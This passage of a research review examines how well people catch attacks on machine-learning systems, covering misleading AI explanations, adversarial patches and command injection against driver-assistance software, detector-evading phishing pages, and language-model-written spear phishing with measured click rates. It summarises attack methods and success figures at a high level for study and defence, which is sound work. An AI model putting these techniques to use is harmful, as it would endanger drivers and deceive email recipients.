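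Fan and colleagues also studied how trust changes over time. Whether the previous answer was right or wrong had almost no effect on trust in the next one, whereas in their earlier simulation each experience shifts the person's reliance. This is likely because nobody told participants whether the answers were right, so they had little to learn from. Trust was 4.1 after one detected attack and almost 2.0 after ten in a row, but Fan and colleagues counted any rating of 1 to 3 as a detection. People who rate everything low will have long runs of detections followed by another low rating, so this pattern may only show that some participants were more sceptical than others.

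### What makes people harder to mislead

Question difficulty had the clearest effect on trust. On easy questions, wrong answers earned 1.29 points less trust than right ones, while on hard questions they earned slightly more. Together with the bird experiment, this suggests that attackers can discredit a model by causing errors on easy tasks, while errors on hard tasks are more likely to be accepted.

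Knowledge also helped. People who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers more than people who relied on the explanation did, but they trusted wrong answers about as much (4.47 versus 4.53). The average for wrong answers probably combines people who recognized the mistake with people who confidently shared it.

The evidence on education and age is weaker. The gap was −0.56 for people with a bachelor's degree and −0.59 for those with a master's, but only −0.19 for those without a degree. It was −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24 and larger for older groups, though the oldest group, with a gap of −1.07, had only five members. The youngest group and the group without a degree may be largely the same people, since undergraduates are young and have not yet earned a degree. Fan and colleagues also treated every answer in these comparisons as independent, although each person gave up to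 40, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

They also describe people with high initial trust in AI as among the most vulnerable. This group rated its trust in wrong answers fairly high, at 4.61, but rated its trust in right answers at 5.78. The gap of −1.17, which is the study's own measure, is one of the best results in the sample. These users seem easy to mislead if judged by their trust in wrong answers, but relatively hard to mislead if judged by their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

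Srinivasan and Thomason ran the most direct test of a countermeasure, adapting an assistant's explanations to each user's trust. The assistant made errors at random, and participants saw the correct answer after each problem. Showing counter-explanations when a user's reported trust was above 8 out of 10 cut over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised final decision accuracy by 8% to 20%.

The study's larger figure, 38%, comes from the supporting explanations, which appeared when trust was below 5 and mainly stopped people from rejecting correct answers. The 10% to 23% result is the relevant one for protection against wrong advice.

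Explanations that appeared on every problem helped less than those that appeared only when trust was very low or very high. When the assistant was overconfident, people who trusted it highly did worse if they always saw counter-explanations than if they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may examine counter-explanations less closely when these always appear.

Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before submitting a final answer reduced their over-reliance, but only laypeople took part in that test. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. A pause adds no text that an attacker could rewrite, but it helps only people who can find the error when they think longer.

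The results held up with a real language model. Among laypeople with high trust, over-reliance (the share of wrong answers people accepted after first disagreeing with them) fell from 56.4% to 42.4% when the model showed an argument for the other answer. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the rate was still high.

All these countermeasures depend on knowing how much the person trusts the assistant, which participants here reported after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers instead, but their best methods had F1 scores of 0.5 or less, where 1 means finding every moment of high or low trust without false alarms. Attackers who time their attacks by a user's trust face the same difficulty unless they have better data, so the simulated attackers who know that trust exactly have an unrealistic advantage.

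Fan and colleagues also propose defences they did not test. One is to have a separate system check every number and citation in an explanation and label each one as verified or not. This would target the feature that made wrong explanations most persuasive. Its effect is hard to predict, because a genuine citation next to a wrong conclusion would still be labelled as verified, which could reassure readers.

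### Doctors with a fallible assistant

Most of these participants had no special training, but Srinivasan and Thomason also tested doctors. They recruited 20 doctors online for each condition and asked them to choose one of four diagnoses for synthetic patients. On their own, the doctors were right 74% of the time, about as often as the assistant (71%).

When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses they had at first disagreed with, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses they had disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise. Expertise doesn't remove the influence of trust, and in this study distrust led doctors to reject good advice more often than trust led them to accept bad advice.

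These percentages are based on small numbers. Twenty doctors had 29 usable cases each, and the assistant was wrong 29% of the time, so it gave fewer than 170 wrong diagnoses, which the researchers then divided by level of trust. The doctors who trusted the assistant most may also have been less sure of themselves, so trust may not explain the whole difference.

Counter-explanations reduced over-reliance among the doctors too, but supporting explanations on every case lowered their accuracy. Hospitals that add explanations to every recommendation could therefore make their doctors less accurate, even without any manipulation.

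Doctors in the experiment learned the right diagnosis after every case, so they could correct their opinion of the assistant more quickly than in a clinic. They also earned only ten cents for each correct answer, and no patient depended on it. The assistant's errors were random, but an attacker could concentrate them on the cases that doctors find hardest, where the laypeople in Fan and colleagues' study were easiest to mislead.

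## Studies of how fast drivers notice and correct a misled vehicle

A driver whose car starts to leave its lane may have only a second or two to react, while a doctor who doubts a suggested diagnosis can usually stop and think. Driving is therefore the main case in which researchers compare the timing of an attack on a model with human reaction time.

Driver assistance systems on sale today mostly operate at what engineers call Level 2. The car controls its speed and its position in the lane, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Since the design relies on the driver to correct the software, an attack does harm only if the correction comes too late:

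time until harm < time to notice + time to act + time for the correction to work

Perception experiments limit how long people see an image. Here the limit is how long they have to put things right.

### Where the 2.5-second driver comes from

Automated lane centring finds the lane lines in the camera image and steers between them. For an early attack on it, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020, *Dirty Road Can Attack*) designed a perturbation that looks like dirt on a road patch, the kind that repair crews lay over cracks. The perturbation leaves the painted lines unchanged, so a person still sees a straight lane while the software detects one that bends.

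The car limits how fast its steering can change, so at 45 mph one misread camera image moves it sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The attack therefore has to mislead the software on image after image, even though the resulting drift changes what the camera records.

Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average driver's reaction time. The car had to drift 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. They used recordings of real drives to test the attack on OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance program that owners can install in many cars. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios and took about 0.9 seconds on average.

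The 2.5 seconds come from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which gives 1.75 seconds for perceiving a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second for acting on it. Other official sources use 3 seconds, and Sato and colleagues chose the lowest value to avoid overstating the attack. However, the figure is for people who are driving the car themselves and need to brake. Sato and colleagues apply it to steering, arguing that a person whose car steers itself is as passive about steering as an ordinary driver is about braking. The argument is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of how fast people correct the steering. Two later studies that simulate the driver also use 2.5 seconds, citing Sato and colleagues.

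Sato and colleagues also tested whether the attack would cause a collision. In a driving simulator, the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time. They then drove a Toyota Camry at about 28 mph on a dead-end road with cardboard boxes just outside the lane, and fed false lane positions into its software. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten attack runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was about 6 metres away. Automatic emergency braking never came on. The Camry test used no physical patch on the road and did not measure whether a driver could have steered back in time.

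### Simulated drivers in security papers

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) added a driver to the simulation in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*. In their attack, malicious software changes the commands that OpenPilot sends to the accelerator, brakes and steering, rather than misleading a vision model. The software does this at dangerous moments, such as when the car is already close to the one ahead.

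Zhou and colleagues' simulated driver responds to warnings from the car and to anomalies, meaning braking, acceleration or steering beyond set limits, or a speed more than 10% above the chosen one. The driver notices an anomaly only if it lasts at least one second, and acts 2.5 seconds after that. At 60 mph (26.8 metres per second), a car covers 67 metres in 2.5 seconds and 94 metres in the full 3.5. However, Zhou and colleagues also write that, to make the attack harder, an anomaly within a single 10-millisecond simulation step attracts the driver's attention. They don't reconcile this with the one-second rule. If the experiments used the 10-millisecond rule, the simulated driver was unusually alert.

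The researchers ran each of six attacks 240 times. A hazard is a dangerous state, such as following too closely or leaving the lane, and an accident is a collision. The table shows the results when the attacker always used the largest command values. The columns without a driver are calculated from the paper's counts of the hazards and accidents that the driver prevented or added.

| Attack | Average time to hazard | Hazards, no driver | Hazards, with driver | Accidents, no driver | Accidents, with driver |
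|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 3.33 s | 240 | 200 | 240 | 120 |
| Braking | 2.62 s | 240 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering left | 1.11 s | 187 | 187 | 175 | 175 |
| Steering right | 1.63 s | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Speeding up and steering | 1.51 s | 240 | 240 | 239 | 240 |
| Braking and steering | 2.63 s | 240 | 138 | 0 | 17 |
| All | 2.04 s | 1,387 | 1,104 | 894 | 792 |

The driver prevented no hazards from steering-only attacks. This follows almost directly from the set-up, in which the driver acted after 2.5 seconds but the hazard arose after 1.6. Against sudden acceleration, the driver halved the number of accidents, but hard braking created new hazards, for example by stopping the car in the middle of the lane.

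Another version of the attack, which kept every command within the limits, caused hazards in 1,201 of 1,440 runs and accidents in 641, and the driver prevented just one hazard. The driver failed to respond because the rules define an anomaly as a value beyond the limits, and the attacker never exceeded them. There was time to react to the acceleration attack, which took about five seconds on average to cause a hazard, twice the driver's reaction time. A person closing in on the car ahead for five seconds would have other clues, such as how quickly it grows in view. The result is therefore good evidence that fixed warning thresholds can miss an attack, but weak evidence that people would.

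In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who could notice more warning signs, including a gap of less than a car's length or being within half a metre of a lane line. They imitated adversarial patches on the road or on the back of the car ahead by feeding OpenPilot errors as large as those reported in earlier studies. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident. But OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the car ahead braked suddenly.

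A driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 40% of accidents when the attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, 48% when it altered the car's path, and 69% when it did both. Chen and colleagues then varied the reaction time. For attacks on the car's path, the driver prevented 77.5% of accidents when reacting after 1 second and 40% after 3.5 seconds. The decline was uneven, with 48% prevented at 2.5 seconds and 53% at 3 seconds. Each figure comes from 120 runs, so chance can easily shift it by four or five points, but the overall decline is too large for chance to explain.

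Other safeguards can help or hinder the driver. Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident caused by a false distance, but only 19% when it used the same falsified data as the rest of the system. In the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding both emergency braking and a check that blocks extreme commands reduced this to 50% to 52%. The command check seems to have caused the drop, because the driver and the check prevented just 38% without emergency braking. Chen and colleagues instead blame emergency braking for overriding the driver.

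### How long real drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how people take back control of a car. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request until the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. It reports a 2019 analysis of 520 cases, in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds.

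That average is close to 2.5 seconds, but using one fixed value for every driver still gives misleading results. Suppose takeover times follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, which is typical of the experiments in the review. If every driver took exactly 2.5 seconds, an attack that needs 3 seconds to do harm would always fail, and one that needs 2 seconds would always succeed. Under the bell curve, the slower attack succeeds against about 31% of drivers and the faster one fails against about 31%. The difference is smaller for very fast attacks, since one that needs 0.9 seconds would still succeed against about 95% of drivers. Real takeover times also have a long tail of slow drivers, so the bell curve understates how many people need much longer than average.

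The time also depends on the situation. In one experiment in the review, young drivers facing an imminent collision took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. In another experiment, drivers who were reading and faced no immediate danger took 3.61 seconds if they were young and 4.33 seconds if they were old. The experiments differ in several ways, so reading may not fully explain the longer times.

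People generally respond faster when a situation is urgent, and they tend to use extra time when they have it. An attack that causes a sudden swerve therefore probably prompts a faster response than one that causes a slow drift, but it also leaves the driver less time. A slow drift may not seem urgent until late.

A bigger problem is that most of these studies measure response time from a warning. For example, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 drivers in a simulator. Seven seconds before a collision, three beeps and a text message prompted them to take over. Each driver went through this nine times and knew to respond immediately.

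An attacker would not warn the driver, and the car's own alarms may fail too. In the Camry test, the lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detection that the attack had misled. Takeover studies, in which the car alerts the driver, therefore reveal little about how long people need to notice a problem. But many of these studies let drivers do something else until the car alerts them. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road and could respond faster.

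Recordings of ordinary driving include takeovers without a warning. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was not simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, typically by only 0.08 seconds.

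The danger often grew after the driver had taken over. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that is 30 metres behind another and approaching at 10 metres per second has 3 seconds left. In 2,031 cases, the gap was still closing when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. This shows that the danger continues after a driver's first input, though the 1.2 seconds is not a reaction time. A simulation that treats an attack as over once the driver acts will therefore overstate how well drivers do.

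Some of these cases resemble the effect of an attack. In 97 of 323 takeovers during a rapid approach, the recorded data on the car ahead were missing, late or inconsistent with the video. The drivers intervened anyway, so people can catch such errors without help. But the data contain only takeovers, so they can't show how often drivers fail to intervene. They also don't clearly mark when each problem began, so they can't be used to calculate how long drivers took to notice.

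### Traffic signs and cars on sale

Attacks on traffic signs can fail before a driver has to react. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from best-selling US brands against published attacks. The attacks use stickers to keep the software from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Because carmakers keep their software secret, the researchers designed the stickers to fool publicly available detection models, then tested whether they also worked on the cars.

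The attacks failed every time in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, and succeeded every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The researchers' versions of the attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, against the public models, so poor replication doesn't explain the difference.

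They found one likely reason in the way commercial systems handle signs. Once the software detects a sign, it stores the sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work every time the software could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and there are n independent chances, then:

P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

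P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the software has ten independent chances to detect a sign on each approach, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time keeps the sign hidden in only 35% of approaches, while a false sign that fools the software 10% of the time appears in 65%. Successive camera images are similar, so the chances aren't independent and the true gap is probably smaller, though it can still be large. When Wang and colleagues accounted for stored signs, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box knowledge of the model.

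In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove two commercial cars past adversarial signs, ten times each, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. A person in the back seat watched the displays, which showed a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign. The test measured only what the displays showed. Such an attack can do harm only if the car acts on the false sign or the driver believes the display over what they see on the road.

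An attack that works in the laboratory can fail on the road because the attacker doesn't know the car's software, because the attack has to work throughout the car's approach, or because another sensor contradicts the camera. Attacks on steering must also push the car far enough off course before the driver corrects it. Sato and colleagues did not test their patch on commercial systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, so its success against OpenPilot may not carry over to them.

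### Drivers who face an attack

None of these security studies tested how drivers respond when an attack misleads the car they are in, and such experiments seem to be rare. In the closest study, a survey, Sato and colleagues showed 100 people still images of the road and asked them to imagine that the car was steering itself. Even with the most visible patch, fewer than 25% said they would take over before the attack began. At 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, fewer than 15% said they would take over with either of the two fainter patches, about the same as with a clean patch.

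The survey is decent evidence that people don't regard a dirty patch as dangerous. But it excluded the most cautious drivers, those who would have taken over on the same road without a patch. A still image also can't show what happens once the car starts to swerve, when a driver might feel the movement or already have a hand on the wheel.

Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study, closer to a real failure, in which 40% of drivers did not react in time to avoid a crash 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. Those 6.2 seconds are more than twice the 2.5 seconds that security papers usually allow for drivers to react, although the cause was a malfunction and not an attack.

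Without experiments on drivers whose cars are under attack, researchers cannot tell how often a driver would notice a misled car in time, or how often the correction would cause a different accident. It is also unclear whether an hour of trouble-free driving slows the response, which matters if an attacker can choose when to strike. A simulator study could test these questions safely. Some drivers would encounter the altered road without being told about attacks, while others would encounter a clean patch or an ordinary steering fault that moves the car by the same amount. Recording the first sign of drift, the driver's first input and any collision would let researchers measure all three delays directly instead of assuming 2.5 seconds.

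## Phishing studies in which an attack must pass a detector and a person

Driving researchers mostly test an attack on the car's software in one experiment and the driver's reactions in another, then join the two with an assumption, such as a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds. Phishing researchers can avoid that assumption. Automatic detectors block many phishing pages, so a page must pass the detector before it can deceive a user. Researchers can test the same pages on both, measuring how often they pass the detector and how often they deceive people, the two rates that determine the final success rate.

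Until recently, almost no studies tested whether a phishing attack could get past both a detector and a person. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 earlier user studies of phishing pages and found none whose pages had evaded a machine learning detector in commercial use. Papers on detectors tended to stop once an attack had evaded the detector, without testing it on people.

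Some detectors learn from features of a page's code, such as whether it contains a login form. Others compare the page's appearance, often just its logo, with a list of known brands, and raise an alarm if the page looks like a brand's but has a different web address. An exact copy is easy for the second kind of detector to flag, but any change the attacker makes to avoid this gives visitors something to notice.

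### Pages chosen because they got through

The most complete comparison comes from Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*. They trained a detector on the code of 30,000 pages, half of them phishing. It caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways (small images in the footer, typos in the text, a password shown in plain characters, or a different background image) and kept only the altered pages the detector missed.

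The study also used real phishing pages that had evaded a company's commercial detector in July 2022. That detector compares how pages look, so the real pages had evaded a different kind of detector than the laboratory pages had.

The participants were 470 people in the United States, recruited online in the summer of 2023. Each rated 15 screenshots of web pages, each from a different well-known brand, on a scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". Half of the participants saw seven legitimate pages and eight ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw seven legitimate pages, four laboratory-altered ones and four real evasive ones. All participants knew the study was about phishing.

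| Type of page | Judged correctly | Differs significantly from ordinary phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 86% and 88% (two groups) | yes |
| Ordinary phishing | 51% | not applicable |
| Altered: typos | 85% | yes |
| Altered: footer images, visible password or background | 50% to 56% | no |
| Real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% | yes |

Three of the four alterations fooled the detector without making people noticeably more suspicious. Each rate is based on 235 answers, so the study could have missed a real difference of up to about seven percentage points in either direction.

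These participants flagged 51% of the ordinary phishing pages but only 14% of the legitimate ones, so they did better than guessing. Their d′, the sensitivity measure from the perception experiments, was about 1.1. Still, they missed nearly half of the phishing pages even though they were looking for them.

Participants who recognised an altered page rarely gave the alteration as a reason, unless it was a typo. Only 3 of 89 usable comments on pages with a changed background mentioned the background. Most people who caught these pages cited something that was already there, such as an odd layout. One participant thought a page with added footer images was probably genuine because it displayed a security firm's certificate.

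Knowing a brand had no measurable effect on accuracy. People who said they visited a brand's website at least sometimes were less accurate on that brand's pages (p = 0.004), by about four percentage points on a page that people judge correctly half the time. Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence. Their statistical model combines legitimate and fake pages, and an overconfident visitor would do better on the legitimate pages and worse on the fakes, so the effect on fakes alone could be larger than four points. Prior knowledge of phishing raised accuracy by 3.6 points, while age, gender and education had no significant effect.

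### What the missing evasion rates would add

Yuan and colleagues kept only the altered pages that evaded their detector, so the evasion rate in their study is 100% for every alteration. They say that typos evade the detector well but don't report how often any alteration does. Without those rates, a page with typos looks like a poor choice for an attacker, since only 15% of people believed it.

The detector misses 2% of ordinary phishing pages, and people believe 49% of them, so about 1% of ordinary pages get past both. Pages with typos deceive only 15% of people, so more than 7% of them (0.01 / 0.15) must evade the detector for them to do better than ordinary pages. The other three alterations deceive about 47% of people, so the corresponding threshold is around 2%.

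*SpacePhish* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that these thresholds matter. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan tested 12 evasion attacks on phishing detectors and found that the realistic ones reduced performance by only 3% to 10%, and that some detectors were immune to the most realistic attacks. If the reduction is in the share of phishing pages caught, 5% to 12% of altered pages would evade a detector that normally misses 2%. Typos would then succeed in about 0.8% to 1.8% of attempts, which may be no better than leaving the page alone, and the other alterations would succeed in about 2% to 6%.

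### People who did not know the subject

Draganovic and colleagues advertised their study on social media as a survey on how people perceive website content, without telling participants that it was about phishing. The 126 participants, mostly from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, saw 18 phishing pages and two legitimate ones. The phishing pages came from a security company whose detector could not classify them confidently and had passed them to human analysts.

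Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's webpage. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. People who knew the brand tended to agree more, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding about regular visitors. IT experts rated the first four phishing pages much as amateurs did, but became more sceptical than amateurs in the second half.

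The order of the pages makes that last result hard to interpret. To avoid arousing suspicion early, the researchers showed every participant the most convincing pages first and the clumsiest last. Ratings fell towards the end, but the pages were also less convincing by then, so the fall does not show how quickly people grow wary.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because someone who recognises a sloppy imitation of Netflix might still agree that the screenshot shows a popular brand's page. A high rating therefore does not always mean that the page deceived the person. Yuan and colleagues also object that the study had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison. Without them, it can show that some evasive pages look convincing, but not whether evading the detector made them less convincing.

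### Altered logos, from the detector to the reader

Attacks on logo detectors show that an attack can be much less effective against a whole system than against one component. *Attacking logo-based phishing detectors with adversarial perturbations* (Lee, Xin and colleagues, 2023) describes computing small changes to brand logos and asking about 250 people how similar the results looked to the originals. People saw the logos alone, not on a page.

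Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024), in *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, later placed 2,057 of those altered logos on phishing pages and tested the pages against PhishIntention, a complete detector. Only 113 pages (5.5%) got through, although the original attack had fooled the logo comparison about 95% of the time in white-box tests. Hao and colleagues had a reason to favor a low figure because they were promoting a rival attack, but they did use the logos from the original attack. The result is consistent with the traffic sign studies, in which attacks that succeeded against one model rarely worked against a complete product.

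Their own attack makes larger changes to the logo while keeping its general look. They tested it on detectors and then on 150 people, using nearly the same design as Yuan and colleagues and also warning participants that the study was about phishing. The 100 people who saw pages with altered logos identified 59% of them as phishing, while the 50 who saw ordinary phishing pages identified 45%. The first group also wrongly flagged fewer legitimate pages (21% against 25%), so the altered logos made the fakes easier to spot. Among people who correctly identified an altered page, 23% mentioned the logo and 36% mentioned other things already on the original page.

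The paper calls 59% "barely better than a coin toss". As in the study by Yuan and colleagues, people did better than that description suggests when false alarms are taken into account, with a d′ of about 1.0, compared with about 0.55 for the ordinary pages.

The paper gives evasion rates by brand, which makes it possible to calculate how often an attack passes both the detector and the person. People believed 41% of the altered pages and 55% of the ordinary ones. In the table, the white-box attacker has an exact copy of PhishIntention, and the black-box attacker practises on a different detector. Each final rate is the evasion rate multiplied by the rate at which people believed the pages.

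| Page | Evades detector, white-box | Final success, white-box | Evades detector, black-box | Final success, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, altered logo | 99% | 41% | 100% | 41% |
| Amazon, altered logo | 54% | 22% | 31% | 13% |
| PayPal, altered logo | 56% | 23% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary phishing page | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for unaltered pages follow Hao and colleagues, who write that these pages cannot get past the detector. People believe unaltered pages more often than altered ones, but the zeros don't reflect this. If the detector missed 1.5% of unaltered PayPal pages, an attacker without a copy of the detector would succeed as often by leaving the logo alone as by altering it (0.015 × 0.55 = 0.8%, where 0.55 is the rate at which people believe the unaltered page).

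The 41% deception rate is an average over 18 brands, measured only on logos that closely resembled the originals, while the evasion rates include less similar logos. Those logos evade the detector more easily and probably deceive fewer people, so the table may overstate the final rates. Even so, the evasion rate varies from 2% to 100% between brands, while the deception rate averages about 40%. In this study, the attacker's knowledge of the detector matters far more than how the page looks to the reader.

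Hao and colleagues also tested a defence in which they retrained the detector on altered logos and added some of them to the list it compares logos against. Fewer than 10% of the attacks then succeeded for 11 of the 18 brands, while false alarms rose from 17 to 23 among 21,974 legitimate pages.

### Messages written by language models

Language models can now write a personalised phishing email for each recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested such emails on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular awareness training. Small, openly available models from late 2024 and early 2025 wrote the personalised emails. A larger 2024 model wrote a generic email inviting recipients to a survey, and a person wrote another that imitated a common password-reset scam.

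| Email | Delivered | Clicked the link | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by language models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a language model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row, apparently because it divides by the 3,310 emails sent rather than the number delivered. It concludes that personalisation by language models "almost triples" the click rate.

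That comparison is not quite fair, because only employees with public information online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. The two groups may behave differently, and some of the addresses without public information may have been inactive. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison. Averaged over three subgroups, about 6.8% of them clicked the language model's generic email and 4.9% clicked the human author's. Compared with these rates, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, which is still substantial but clearly smaller than the headline figure.

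The email's topic is also part of the difference. The personalised emails were mostly about academic matters such as conferences, which university staff expect to hear about from strangers, while the human author's generic email resembled earlier training exercises.

The click rate on personalised emails was 6.3% for employees with the most public information about them and about 12% for those with little or a moderate amount. The researchers attribute this to the models paraphrasing long profiles and losing the specific details. Employees with long profiles may also be more careful in general, though their click rates on generic emails were not significantly lower.

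The human author still did best, at 24.2%. With 99 recipients, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 33%, all of which is above the language models' rate. But the author was a senior security researcher who spent seven minutes on each recipient, while the models took about 45 seconds and cost less than three cents per email.

Earlier trials disagree about whether machine-written phishing emails work as well as human-written ones. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (Bethany and colleagues, 2024) tested emails on about 9,000 employees of a large public university, and according to Czybik and colleagues, the machine-written ones could match those written by people. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled test with 112 people. Up to 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, a 2023 model, and up to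 79% clicked on emails that people had written using psychological techniques.

In a later test of personalised emails, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports click rates of 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated ones, 56% for automated ones with human help and 12% for a control group. The 101 participants were split into four groups of roughly 25, so the true rate behind a reported 54% could easily be 35% or 73%. The study shows that expert and automated emails both did much better than the control, but it is too small to show that they are equally effective. Its estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable comes from an economic analysis, not from observed profits.

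Companies' own figures need more caution. Czybik and colleagues cite a claim by Barracuda Networks, which sells email security, that personalised phishing accounts for 0.1% of phishing emails but 66% of data breaches. Barracuda has a commercial interest in making the threat look large, and linking a breach to one email takes judgement.

Czybik and colleagues had the university's spam filter let all their emails through to make sure they arrived. When they tested 3,949 of the emails against the filter and another security system, the two flagged only one. Almost 100% of the emails would therefore have passed detection, so the final success rate is nearly equal to the click rate. Other software may do better. In the 2026 study with 101 participants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, classified 381 emails with a reported accuracy of 97.25% and no false alarms. Those were different emails,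 so this is only weak evidence about whether it would have caught the university's.

### Warnings, difficulty and what a click means

Telling people that a study is about phishing makes them more vigilant. Yuan and colleagues told their participants in order to estimate the best that users can do. Of the 17 earlier studies that Draganovic and colleagues reviewed, only two clearly hid the subject from participants. The university staff in Czybik and colleagues' study knew that a phishing exercise was coming, though not when. Czybik and colleagues cite a study by Baillon and colleagues in which people without such a briefing clicked more often, and conclude that their own rates are probably too low.

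Laboratory ratings also don't measure whether people click, since someone who rates an email carefully in a study may click on the same email when busy at work. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares how suspicious people find personalised emails written by language models and real phishing emails, but for ethical reasons sends none to targets. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asks people what they would do with such a message, and treats their answers as a separate measure from behaviour in the field.

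Click rates also depend on how hard the message is to recognise as phishing. The NIST Phish Scale rates this difficulty by the number of visible clues in a message and how well its story fits the recipient's work. A 4% click rate on a clumsy email may be a worse sign for an organisation than 10% on a convincing one. The human-written generic email at the German university had a click rate of 4.1%, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% for two similar exercises in 2024. Staff may have improved, or this email may have been easier to spot.

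Sending several messages to the same people helps to separate the two. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) tested a company's employees with eight emails of varying difficulty over more than a year. The company cancelled one planned exercise, a fake request from its chief executive, because it caused unwanted confusion. Organisations are likely to avoid the most alarming messages, so trials probably underrepresent some that real attackers would send.

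User reports have a different bias, because they leave out messages that deceived everyone who read them. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, analysed messages that had passed every automatic defence at five companies before employees reported them. The collection is useful for improving filters, but it can't show how often people are deceived.

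Finally, a click is not a loss. After clicking, a person may close the page, or enter a password that a second login step makes useless. Czybik and colleagues recorded only clicks, so the share of staff who would have given away a working password is probably lower than 10%. For an organisation, though, a single compromised account can be enough. If each recipient clicks independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n recipients clicks is:

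P(at least one click) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten recipients, the chance of at least one click is 34% at a click rate of 4% and 65% at 10%, so personalisation makes a real difference. With 100 recipients, it is 98% at the lower rate and practically certain at the higher one. An attacker who can write to a whole department therefore hardly needs personalisation to get one click. This supports the first recommendation of Czybik and colleagues, to limit what a compromised account can reach, for example with extra login steps and separated networks.

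## What practitioners report and what recorded attacks show

Phishing studies measure how well an attack works, but researchers choose the attacks, so the results don't show which ones real attackers use. To find out, other researchers have asked the people who build and run machine learning systems what they have seen, and have examined records of failures and incidents.

### What 139 practitioners had met

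The earliest evidence came from interviews. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that a 2020 study of 28 organisations found that they worried most about poisoning, and that Bieringer and colleagues found signs of rudimentary attacks in 15 interviews with practitioners. Fifteen interviews can show that attacks happen but are too few to estimate how often.

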